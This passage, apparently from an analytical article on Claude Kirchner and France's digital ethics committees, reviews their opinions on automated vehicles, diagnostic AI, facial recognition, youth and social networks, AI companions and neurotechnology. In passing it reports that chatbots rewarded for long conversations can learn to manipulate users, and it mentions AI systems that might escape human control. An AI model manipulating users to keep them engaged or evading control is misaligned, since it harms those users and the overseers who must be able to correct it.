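The government aimed to make France Europe's preferred place for automated road services between 2022 and 2025. French rules allow services with no driver on board on predefined routes or in predefined zones, once an approved body has reviewed the safety case and the organiser has given its approval. But the large driverless taxi fleets developed in American and Chinese cities, while French services have mostly been shuttles and minibuses on fixed routes.

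Public debate often turns to a rarer problem: if a crash is unavoidable, whom should the car hit? The question resembles the philosophers' trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. CNPEN considered this a thought experiment about human choice that leaves out what a real car faces, such as uncertain data and very little time. It added that a car isn't a moral agent, because its designers have fixed its algorithms in advance. It listed five options that could be combined:

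- keep automated vehicles out of some areas;
- give them separate lanes;
- let the car choose at random;
- write explicit rules into law;
- program no special treatment of dilemmas at all.

The committee recommended none of them. *Who's driving that trolley?*, an article that follows the members at work, describes some braking and others accelerating before they all step sideways. This part of the opinion reads roughly the same way.

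The point about moral agency is right but doesn't settle much. If designers fix the method in advance, the choice is theirs, and the public can reasonably ask what it is. Leaving dilemmas out of the program doesn't avoid this, since ordinary driving software must still weigh passing close to a cyclist against braking hard in front of a lorry. Random choice looks like the worst option. If steering left carries a 10% risk of killing someone and steering right a 50% risk, tossing a coin gives a 30% risk. People would be exposed to the extra danger so that nobody mistakes the car for a moral agent. A German ethics commission had been more definite in 2017, saying that cars should protect people before animals and property and make no distinction between people.

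On personal freedom, the committee warned that data from automated cars could gradually lead to permanent surveillance of passengers and passers-by. It opposed locking or moving a car against the user's wishes, except at the request of public authorities acting within a precise legal framework. It also wanted every private car to keep a manual mode, but did not weigh the risk this would pose to other road users if automated driving proved much safer.

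The members doubted the environmental case too. They compared the extra energy that sensors and computers use, between 3 and 20%, with a possible saving of 9% from smoother driving. The comparison is misleading because *Life Cycle Assessment of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Gawron et al., 2018), which the committee cites, gives the 9% as a net saving, after subtracting the extra consumption. The committee's other worry, that owners may send empty cars round the streets if driving costs less than parking, is sounder. It asked for an environmental approval process that includes the roadside and digital infrastructure. It also asked for forecasts by sector and suitable training for bus, taxi and lorry drivers, whose jobs are at risk, and wanted citizens to have a say before automated vehicles arrive in their area.

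### Medical diagnosis

The pilot committee and the CCNE adopted CCNE and CNPEN's *Medical Diagnosis and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in separate unanimous votes on 23 and 24 November 2022. They made it public on 10 January 2023 with a press release, *Diagnostic Médical et Intelligence Artificielle* (2023). The opinion covers software that helps doctors reach a diagnosis, often by analysing images. The committees argued that a doctor combines step-by-step reasoning with a "global" judgement that draws on experience, intuition and the particular patient. They saw the software as an extension of the step-by-step reasoning, and thought the doctor needs the global judgement to assess its results.

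Such software can miss real cases or raise false alarms, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. In an invented example, 60 of 10,000 people have cancer. The software flags 54 of them, a sensitivity of 90%, but it also flags 5% of the 9,940 people without cancer, which is 497. Only 54 of its 551 alarms are correct, a precision of about 10%. It still classifies 95% of all the people correctly, but software that never raised an alarm would classify 99.4% correctly and find no cancers.

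The committees cite a detection accuracy "close to 95%" for recent cancer-imaging systems, but this figure means little without the sensitivity and specificity. They first warn that industry must clearly explain the trade-off between those two measures, because developers usually set the balance rather than doctors.

The opinion contains sixteen recommendations and seven warnings. It says doctors should mention the software in the medical report and keep control at every stage, from ordering an examination to interpreting its results. Teaching and research should continue on diagnostic methods that don't use AI. The software's makers should offer some explicability, meaning a reason for each result that the doctor can understand and that reflects how the software actually works. They should also justify their promises and publish negative results. The committees cite IBM's Watson Health as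 a cautionary example. IBM promised it would diagnose certain cancers more reliably than doctors, but sold it to a private equity company in 2022.

The demands on regulators address a gap in the rules. A device needs a CE mark before sale, but the mark doesn't show that patients benefit. The French health authority, HAS, assesses benefit only for devices that health insurance reimburses to patients, so it assesses almost none of the algorithms that professionals use. The committees recommended clinical trials, like those for medicines, to weigh benefits and risks. This is probably the most useful recommendation in the opinion, because trials would measure benefits that are otherwise only promised.

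Human oversight of a diagnosis has two levels. The doctor must know the software's limits, be able to interpret its result, and be free to overrule it. At the second level, "human guarantee colleges" of designers, health professionals and patient representatives would supervise the software in use. The committees identified one existing practice that fell short, in which software could send images marked as showing a fracture or a breast lesion to a hospital's central archive before any radiologist had checked the marking.

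A tired doctor, or a junior one who trusts the machine over their own judgment, may approve whatever it proposes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 45%.

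Explanations may help less than the committees hoped. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 American clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, from 73%, and highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model did not significantly reduce the loss.

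There is also some evidence for the loss of expertise that the committees feared. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall.

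However, refusing the software would also harm patients. In *Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence Trial*, Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers than standard screening and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. The software sorted the images by risk, and a second radiologist read only the riskiest. In other settings, the doctor may perform worse than the software. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) found that physicians scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%.

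Requiring that a human have the last word therefore guarantees neither safety nor accuracy, and a lot depends on how hospitals organise the check. Doctors could record their own reading before they see the machine's. Hospitals could slip in cases with known errors, and track how often doctors overrule the software and how often they are right to. The committees' call for thorough studies of how people and these systems interact still looks sound.

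Patients also need someone to hold liable when they are harmed. The committees pointed to a directive the European Commission proposed in September 2022. Under that proposal, a lack of human control would have made it easier for a patient to prove that a manufacturer's fault caused the harm. The Commission abandoned it in 2025. A separate directive on defective products, which explicitly covers software, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

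The CCNE and the pilot committee dealt with the collection and sharing of medical data in their joint opinion on health data platforms.

### Facial, postural and behavioural recognition

Kirchner belonged to the working group for CNPEN's *Ethical issues of facial, posture and behavioural recognition technologies* (2023), which the members adopted unanimously on 20 November 2023. Karine Dognin-Sauze and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia were the rapporteurs. In CNPEN's (2024) press release of 29 January 2024, Ganascia said the opinion was meant neither to condemn nor to glorify these technologies.

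The committee distinguished three tasks. Authentication checks that people are who they claim to be, as at a passport gate. Identification looks for one person among many. Categorisation sorts people by age, behaviour, emotion or some other trait.

The first two differ greatly in scale. A passport gate makes one comparison per traveller, while a street camera that checks 100,000 passers-by against a list of 1,000 wanted people makes 100 million. If the software wrongly matched two different faces once in a million comparisons, a rate chosen for illustration, the camera would produce about 100 false matches. The committee likewise questioned police use when the number of people checked is out of proportion to the aim of finding one person.

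Its 19 recommendations fall under seven headings:

| Subject | What the committee asks |
|---|---|
| Purpose | State the purpose and show that the system serves it; map the risks to rights; plan independent inspections |
| Proportionality | Give evidence that the system is necessary and appropriate |
| Transparency | Describe the equipment, tests and training data; publish evaluations; avoid misleading words |
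| Bias | Warn operators about it; promote research to measure and limit it |
| Trials | Set a protocol, with an independent audit; don't call ordinary deployment an experiment; bring several disciplines together |
| Conditions of use | Keep to the declared purpose; evaluate real use; define the operators' role; offer an alternative without biometrics |
| Cost | Count staff, maintenance and environmental costs, and compare them with other solutions |

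The request about misleading words continues the argument over "autonomous" cars. In March 2022 the committee had already advised against calling cameras "intelligent" or "augmented", in its comments on a draft by the data protection authority, *Projet de position relative aux conditions de déploiement des caméras dites « intelligentes »* (2022). This attention to wording can become a distraction. Some members of parliament had argued that camera software could discriminate if the algorithm "considers" a skin colour or a garment a sign of risk. CNPEN objected, correctly, that algorithms don't consider anything, but using a different verb would not change the discrimination.

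The committee saw facial recognition as a trade-off between security, convenience and liberty, and its analysis of convenience was the strongest. Airport passengers accept face scans because they save time, and each use makes the next one seem normal. The members doubted that face-scanning doors for athletes and staff at the Tokyo Olympics were more useful than a magnetic card. They wrote that anyone who refuses a scan must have an alternative that doesn't penalise them, particularly with longer waits.

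On security, the committee wanted checks on whether cameras reduce crime or just move it elsewhere. It held that a facial recognition match is a clue, never proof, and that a human supervisor must make the final decision. But it admitted that real-time systems often work too fast for effective supervision and that people tend to believe the machine.

The opinion is weaker on liberty. It describes two uses as inherently problematic: inferring traits such as sexual orientation or political opinion, and reading emotions, especially in recruitment or legal proceedings. But none of its recommendations would ban either. The committee preferred to judge each use separately, partly because a general ban or moratorium on research would also affect harmless work such as object recognition. It acknowledged, though, that surveillance changes society gradually, without people noticing. Case-by-case review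 is badly suited to that danger, because each camera may look reasonable on its own and nobody decides how much surveillance there should be overall.

The EU AI Act sets limits that the committee left open. Since February 2025 it has banned using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation. It has also banned emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and the untargeted collection of face images from the internet to build recognition databases. The American company Clearview AI built its database this way. The committee had condemned uses that Clearview proposed in Ukraine, such as publishing images of Russian prisoners.

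Police may not use live remote biometrics to identify people in public places, except when searching for certain victims or missing people, responding to threats to life or threats of terrorism, or looking for suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must authorise each use, though in urgent cases the authorisation can follow within 24 hours. A member state must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, and France had not done so when the ban took effect. According to a report by the Assemblée nationale, French police can use facial recognition on the criminal-records file under judicial control, but the technology's use in France is very limited.

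The law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics allowed a trial of software designed to detect events such as crowd surges or abandoned parcels without identifying anyone. This came close to the kind of test the ethics committee wanted. An evaluation committee under Christian Vigouroux, a senior member of the Conseil d'État, reported in early 2025 that the software did fairly well at detecting people in forbidden zones but poorly with abandoned objects and falls. Parliament still voted in March 2025 to extend the trial, which was due to end that month. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension on procedural grounds, and the government then put it into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. The ethics committee's opinion had repeated a warning from the Conseil d'État that authorities sometimes set up an experiment to make a reform easier to accept, rather than to find out whether it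 works.

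## Kirchner's case for ethics advice, and the objections to it

Kirchner's public statements on governance are short and consistent. In a statement CCNEN published on his appointment in February 2025, he defined digital ethics as reflection on human conduct and the values behind it, and said it builds trust, social cohesion and competitiveness. In September, when CCNEN announced its members, he said ethics helps progress rather than holding it back. In April 2026 he said innovation must continue to serve people.

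None of these statements explains why ethics would make a country more competitive, but a remark Kirchner made about the 2021 chatbot opinion suggests a reason. He told Le Quotidien du Pharmacien that the aim was to "create a standard", as Europe had done with the GDPR, its data protection regulation, which now influences practice well beyond Europe. If the rest of the world adopts a country's rules, that country's companies already comply with them.

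The February 2025 press release went further and presented ethics, competitiveness and innovation as reinforcing one another. But these goals can conflict. Companies already have a reason to act ethically when it is profitable, so a committee matters most when it isn't. Kirchner could answer that an innovation counts as progress only if it benefits people, so stopping a harmful one doesn't hold back progress. But that makes his claim true by definition, and it would hardly reassure a company whose product the committee wants to ban.

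The pandemic provides a rough test of the claim about trust. Kirchner told other European ethics councils in November 2020 that the committee had called on 29 April for a contact-tracing application under French or European "sovereign control", subject to an independent decision on its ethical qualities. France launched a voluntary application, StopCovid, on 2 June. It had about 1.9 million downloads in its first three weeks and alerted 14 users. Germany's application, built on a system from Apple and Google, had about 12 million downloads in its first week. The comparison suggests that advice from a committee few people have heard of won't build much trust by itself. It doesn't show that ethics advice fails to build trust, because the two applications differed in technical design and much else.

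Neither the 2020 talk nor the statements of 2025 and 2026 mention superintelligence, a pause in AI development or binding international limits.

### Whether ethics advice replaces law

Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) that technology companies promoted ethics to avoid legal restrictions. Companies can accept voluntary principles, and even mild laws that require technical adjustments, but they want to avoid laws that ban a profitable use. On this view, discussion of ethics helps them because it focuses on how to deploy a system responsibly rather than whether to deploy it at all.

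The philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to the expert group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. He was assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. In *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019), he wrote that the group dropped the term under pressure from industry and turned the prohibitions into mere "concerns". Raja Chatila, a member of both French digital ethics committees, also sat in the group, and Kirchner listed the group in his 2020 talk among the bodies with which the pilot committee had active connections.

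Kirchner has conceded a little of this. In *Pourquoi l'éthique du numérique*, the abstract of a lecture for French and African computer scientists, he called the renewed interest in ethics fundamental but sometimes "somewhat opportunistic", though he did not say whose interest he meant (Kirchner, 2020).

The history of French bioethics is a better reply than any of his statements. The CCNE began work in 1983, and Parliament passed bioethics laws in 1994, 2004, 2011 and 2021. The law now requires a national public debate before each reform. CCNE's *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026), by the organisers of this year's debate, describes this link between ethical reflection and lawmaking as a French peculiarity. It also acknowledges that some of the CCNE's opinions took more than ten years to become law. Ethics advice did lead to binding rules, but the first laws came eleven years after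 the CCNE began work, which is about as long as OpenAI has existed.

European AI law came faster, with the Commission proposing the AI Act two years after the guidelines that disappointed Metzinger. The adopted text bans social scoring, one of his red lines, but does not cover military uses. So the guidelines did not replace law, though it's hard to know whether the law would have come sooner without them.

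A more modest version of Ochigame's argument still holds, which is that ethics bodies may favour mild rules over bans. The pilot committee's opinion on facial recognition is consistent with this, because it only criticised several uses that European legislators later prohibited.

### Whether Europe already has too many rules

The opposite complaint comes from business and from some former ministers. Cédric O, one of the two ministers who requested the pilot committee's first opinion, later advised the French AI company Mistral. In June 2023 he joined more than 150 executives in signing an open letter against the draft AI Act. They argued that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty without dealing effectively with the risks. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made a similar complaint in *The Future of European Competitiveness*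 (2024). He counted about 100 technology laws in the EU and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Large companies can pay lawyers to handle these rules, but a start-up may be unable to and may choose to grow elsewhere.

The GDPR, the law that Kirchner chose as his model, provides evidence for this. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million applications in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available applications and that the number of new ones fell by half. Some of those applications were no loss, and the study can't measure the value of the privacy that people gained. Still, a fall of that size is hard to reconcile with the idea that ethical rules don't slow innovation.

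Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, disputes the wider conclusion. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to a fragmented market, a shortage of risk capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent. These factors plausibly explain why Europe has no Google, but they don't explain why so many applications disappeared when the GDPR took effect.

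A company can ignore an ethics opinion at no cost until legislators act on it. Some of the committee's proposals, such as clinical trials for diagnostic software, would be expensive if they became law. The honest defence of such proposals is that they would slow some products down but would be worth it. Kirchner's remark about brakes is inconsistent with that defence, though his committee has relied on it in practice.

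### Young people, social networks and AI companions

On 23 February 2026 the CCNE and the CCNEN issued a joint declaration, *Les jeunes face aux réseaux sociaux numériques*. The European Commission had just provisionally found that TikTok's addictive design breaks European law. According to figures the committees took from Arcom, the French media regulator, more than four in five people aged 11 to 17 in France use a large platform every day. Nearly half of children start before they are 13.

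The committees argue that because platforms' business models depend on attention, their algorithms select whatever keeps people watching. For some users, this produces what the committees call a spiral effect. For example, a teenager who lingers on a video about dieting gets more of them, then more extreme ones. The declaration relies on a report by the health agency ANSES, which links social networks to anxiety, depression, poor sleep and, in the worst cases, self-harm and suicide.

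The research as a whole does not support describing the threat as "confirmed", as the title does. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being among adolescents in three large surveys. A tiny average effect can hide serious harm to a minority, and the spiral effect is a reason to expect such harm. But protecting a vulnerable minority is a different argument for rules from preventing harm to young people in general, and the committees moved between the two.

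They extended the charge of toxic and addictive design to generative AI and to "AI companions", chatbots that companies offer as friends or partners. None of the declaration's three listed sources is about companions, but the extension is reasonable because the pilot committee had explained in 2021 how rewarding a chatbot for long conversations can teach it to manipulate people. Later evidence offers some support. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 adults for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it, though lonely people may just use chatbots more.

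The committees' remedy is protective default settings for the young and simple controls that let all users adjust what the algorithm recommends. They wrote that designers alone must be responsible for this, not users or their parents. The rule is sensible for settings, since parents can't redesign a feed and most people never change a default. But it can't apply to every harm in the declaration, because some, such as cyberbullying, are committed by other users. The pilot committee was more careful in 2021, when it said that users who misuse a chatbot share the responsibility.

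The text is also less firm than its tone suggests. Under a heading about making designers face their responsibilities, the committees wrote only that such requirements "could be" a strong measure for states to impose. French politicians were debating whether to ban social networks for children under 15, and the Assemblée nationale had voted for a ban in January. The committees took no position on a ban and instead described a tension between protecting children and letting them gradually learn to judge for themselves.

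Despite that tension, an advisory committee can still take a side. According to Atlantico's *Majorité numérique* (2026), Germany's ethics council did so in June when it rejected a general ban for minors and challenged the basis of the French bill. Whether or not the council was right, a minister who read its opinion would have known what it advised.

By November, President Macron was using firmer language about AI than either French committee. Loupia (2026), in *Chatbots, jouets connectés*, quoted him saying that AI uses that put children at risk must be banned. The article also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were due to commit to a charter at the Paris Peace Forum. Ochigame would presumably warn that the charter might take the place of a ban.

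### Brain implants and the data of the body

The committee asked for a firm rule most clearly in its joint opinion on neurotechnology. The opinion covers digital devices that measure, analyse or alter nervous system activity, from headbands that record brain waves to implanted electrodes. In their press release of 7 April 2026, CCNE and CCNEN recommended a ban on invasive devices outside medicine. They also asked for strict limits on other non-medical uses, stronger safety and cybersecurity requirements, and special protection for children and adolescents, whose nervous systems are still developing.

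The committees argued for the ban by weighing risks against benefits. An implant requires surgery, which can cause bleeding or infection. A paralysed person who can use a computer again may gain enough to justify that risk, but the committees considered the benefits for healthy people uncertain and the risks poorly documented. French law already lets the government ban a brain-altering device by decree if it poses, or is suspected of posing, a serious danger to health. The committees' proposal would reverse the burden of proof outside medicine, where nobody would have to show that a particular implant was dangerous.

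There are also arguments for allowing invasive implants in healthy people. Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, writes that these implants may hold great promise but also raise problems of privacy, autonomy and inequality. Adults may already choose cosmetic surgery, which has risks and no medical purpose. The line between treatment and enhancement is also unclear. The first person to receive an implant from the American company Neuralink, a man paralysed below the shoulders, used it to play chess and video games. His implant had a medical purpose, but it's less clear whether the same device would have one for a person with a mild tremor who wanted to type faster.

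On balance the ban looks right for now. Nobody sells enhancement implants to healthy people in France, so few would lose anything, and the committees asked for regular reviews of the rules. Still, the ban deliberately slows the technology, and it fits badly with the pilot committee's 2023 advice that designers of generative AI should not restrict their models beyond what proven risks justify. With implants, the committees treated a lack of evidence about risk as a reason for caution. The same reasoning would support precautions against AI systems that might escape human control, a danger the pilot committee had set aside.

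The recommendations on neural data are more technical but would affect more people. The GDPR forbids the processing of sensitive data, such as health records, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A headband that shows an employer how well a worker is concentrating doesn't obviously collect health data, so these stricter rules might not apply. The committees want the law to treat all neural data as sensitive and to require explicit and informed consent. Consent is a weak protection at work, where people can be penalised for refusing. The committees seem to have recognised this, since they separately asked for measures to prevent discrimination based on neural data, particularly in employment.

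A rule limited to signals from the nervous system would still miss some revealing data. The pilot committee's last opinion covered metaverses, virtual worlds that people usually enter through a headset. A headset has to track its wearer's movements to work, and those movements are enough to identify the person. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, Nair and colleagues (2023) could pick out one player among more than 50,000 with 94% accuracy from 100 seconds of movement. The law would probably do better to protect people against what companies can infer about them, whichever part of the body the signal comes from.

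### Independence and influence

The members are unpaid, so none of them depends on the committee for a living. But this also favours people whose employers can spare them, and many of those employers are public research bodies that depend largely on state funding. That may matter more than the fact that ministers proposed seven of the twenty members. In spring 2020, the government put Inria in charge of developing StopCovid while the pilot committee was preparing its opinion on tracing applications. Inria was Kirchner's own institute and also lent the committee staff. There's no sign that the members were lenient towards the project, and they asked for outside audits, but a committee less close to Inria would have been more credible.

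France also chooses the two presidents differently. On 4 December 2026 the French presidency announced Hervé Chneiweiss as its choice for president of the CCNE (Élysée, *Proposition de nomination d’Hervé Chneiweiss comme président*, 2026). Parliamentary committees can block a nomination to that post by a three-fifths vote. Macron appointed Kirchner by decree, apparently without that check.

Kirchner also sits on the ethics and scientific committee of Viginum, the state service that detects foreign interference in online debate. Helping to supervise the service from outside its staff is consistent with the pilot committee's 2020 warning against leaving the control of platforms' moderation to the state alone.

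Kirchner has also worked with the think tank Renaissance Numérique. Its members include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and TikTok, and Jean-Luc Sauron, a member of Kirchner's committee, is on its board. According to the think tank's *Rapport d'activité 2025*, discussions with Kirchner led to a charter that requires its leaders to declare conflicts of interest and gives funders no say over the content of its work. A sceptic could see this as technology companies using the association to look respectable. It is also one of the few cases where somebody has publicly credited Kirchner's advice with a specific change.

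Kirchner's influence on the state is harder to trace. CNIL, the data protection authority, has had a legal mission to reflect on digital ethics since 2016, according to its *Évènement air 2026*, and unlike Kirchner's committee it can fine companies. The committee's thinking may have reached the 2026 commission on generative AI and vulnerability through the two people who sat on both. But the digital minister gave that work to another council, which suggests that the government doesn't see the committee as the obvious choice, even on a subject the committee had studied since 2020.

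The February declaration probably did not influence the legislation on young people. The Assemblée nationale voted for the age limit before the declaration appeared, and the declaration neither supported nor opposed the limit.

The neurotechnology opinion has a better chance of having influence. The committees asked for the subject to be included in the national bioethics debate and in the next bioethics law. The debate's summary report of June 2026 has a chapter on neuroscience and another on digital technology, AI and health. These chapters are weak evidence of the opinion's influence, because the 2021 law already dealt with neuroscience and the debate had begun before the opinion came out. In December the CCNE followed with its opinion 153, which also covers neuroscience and AI. The CCNE's *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* presents opinion 153 as a "compass" for the future law.

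Chneiweiss, a neurobiologist, co-chaired the expert group that prepared UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, so the CCNE is unlikely to drop the subject if he takes over. But Parliament has not yet passed the new bioethics law, so the ban on implants outside medicine is still a proposal.
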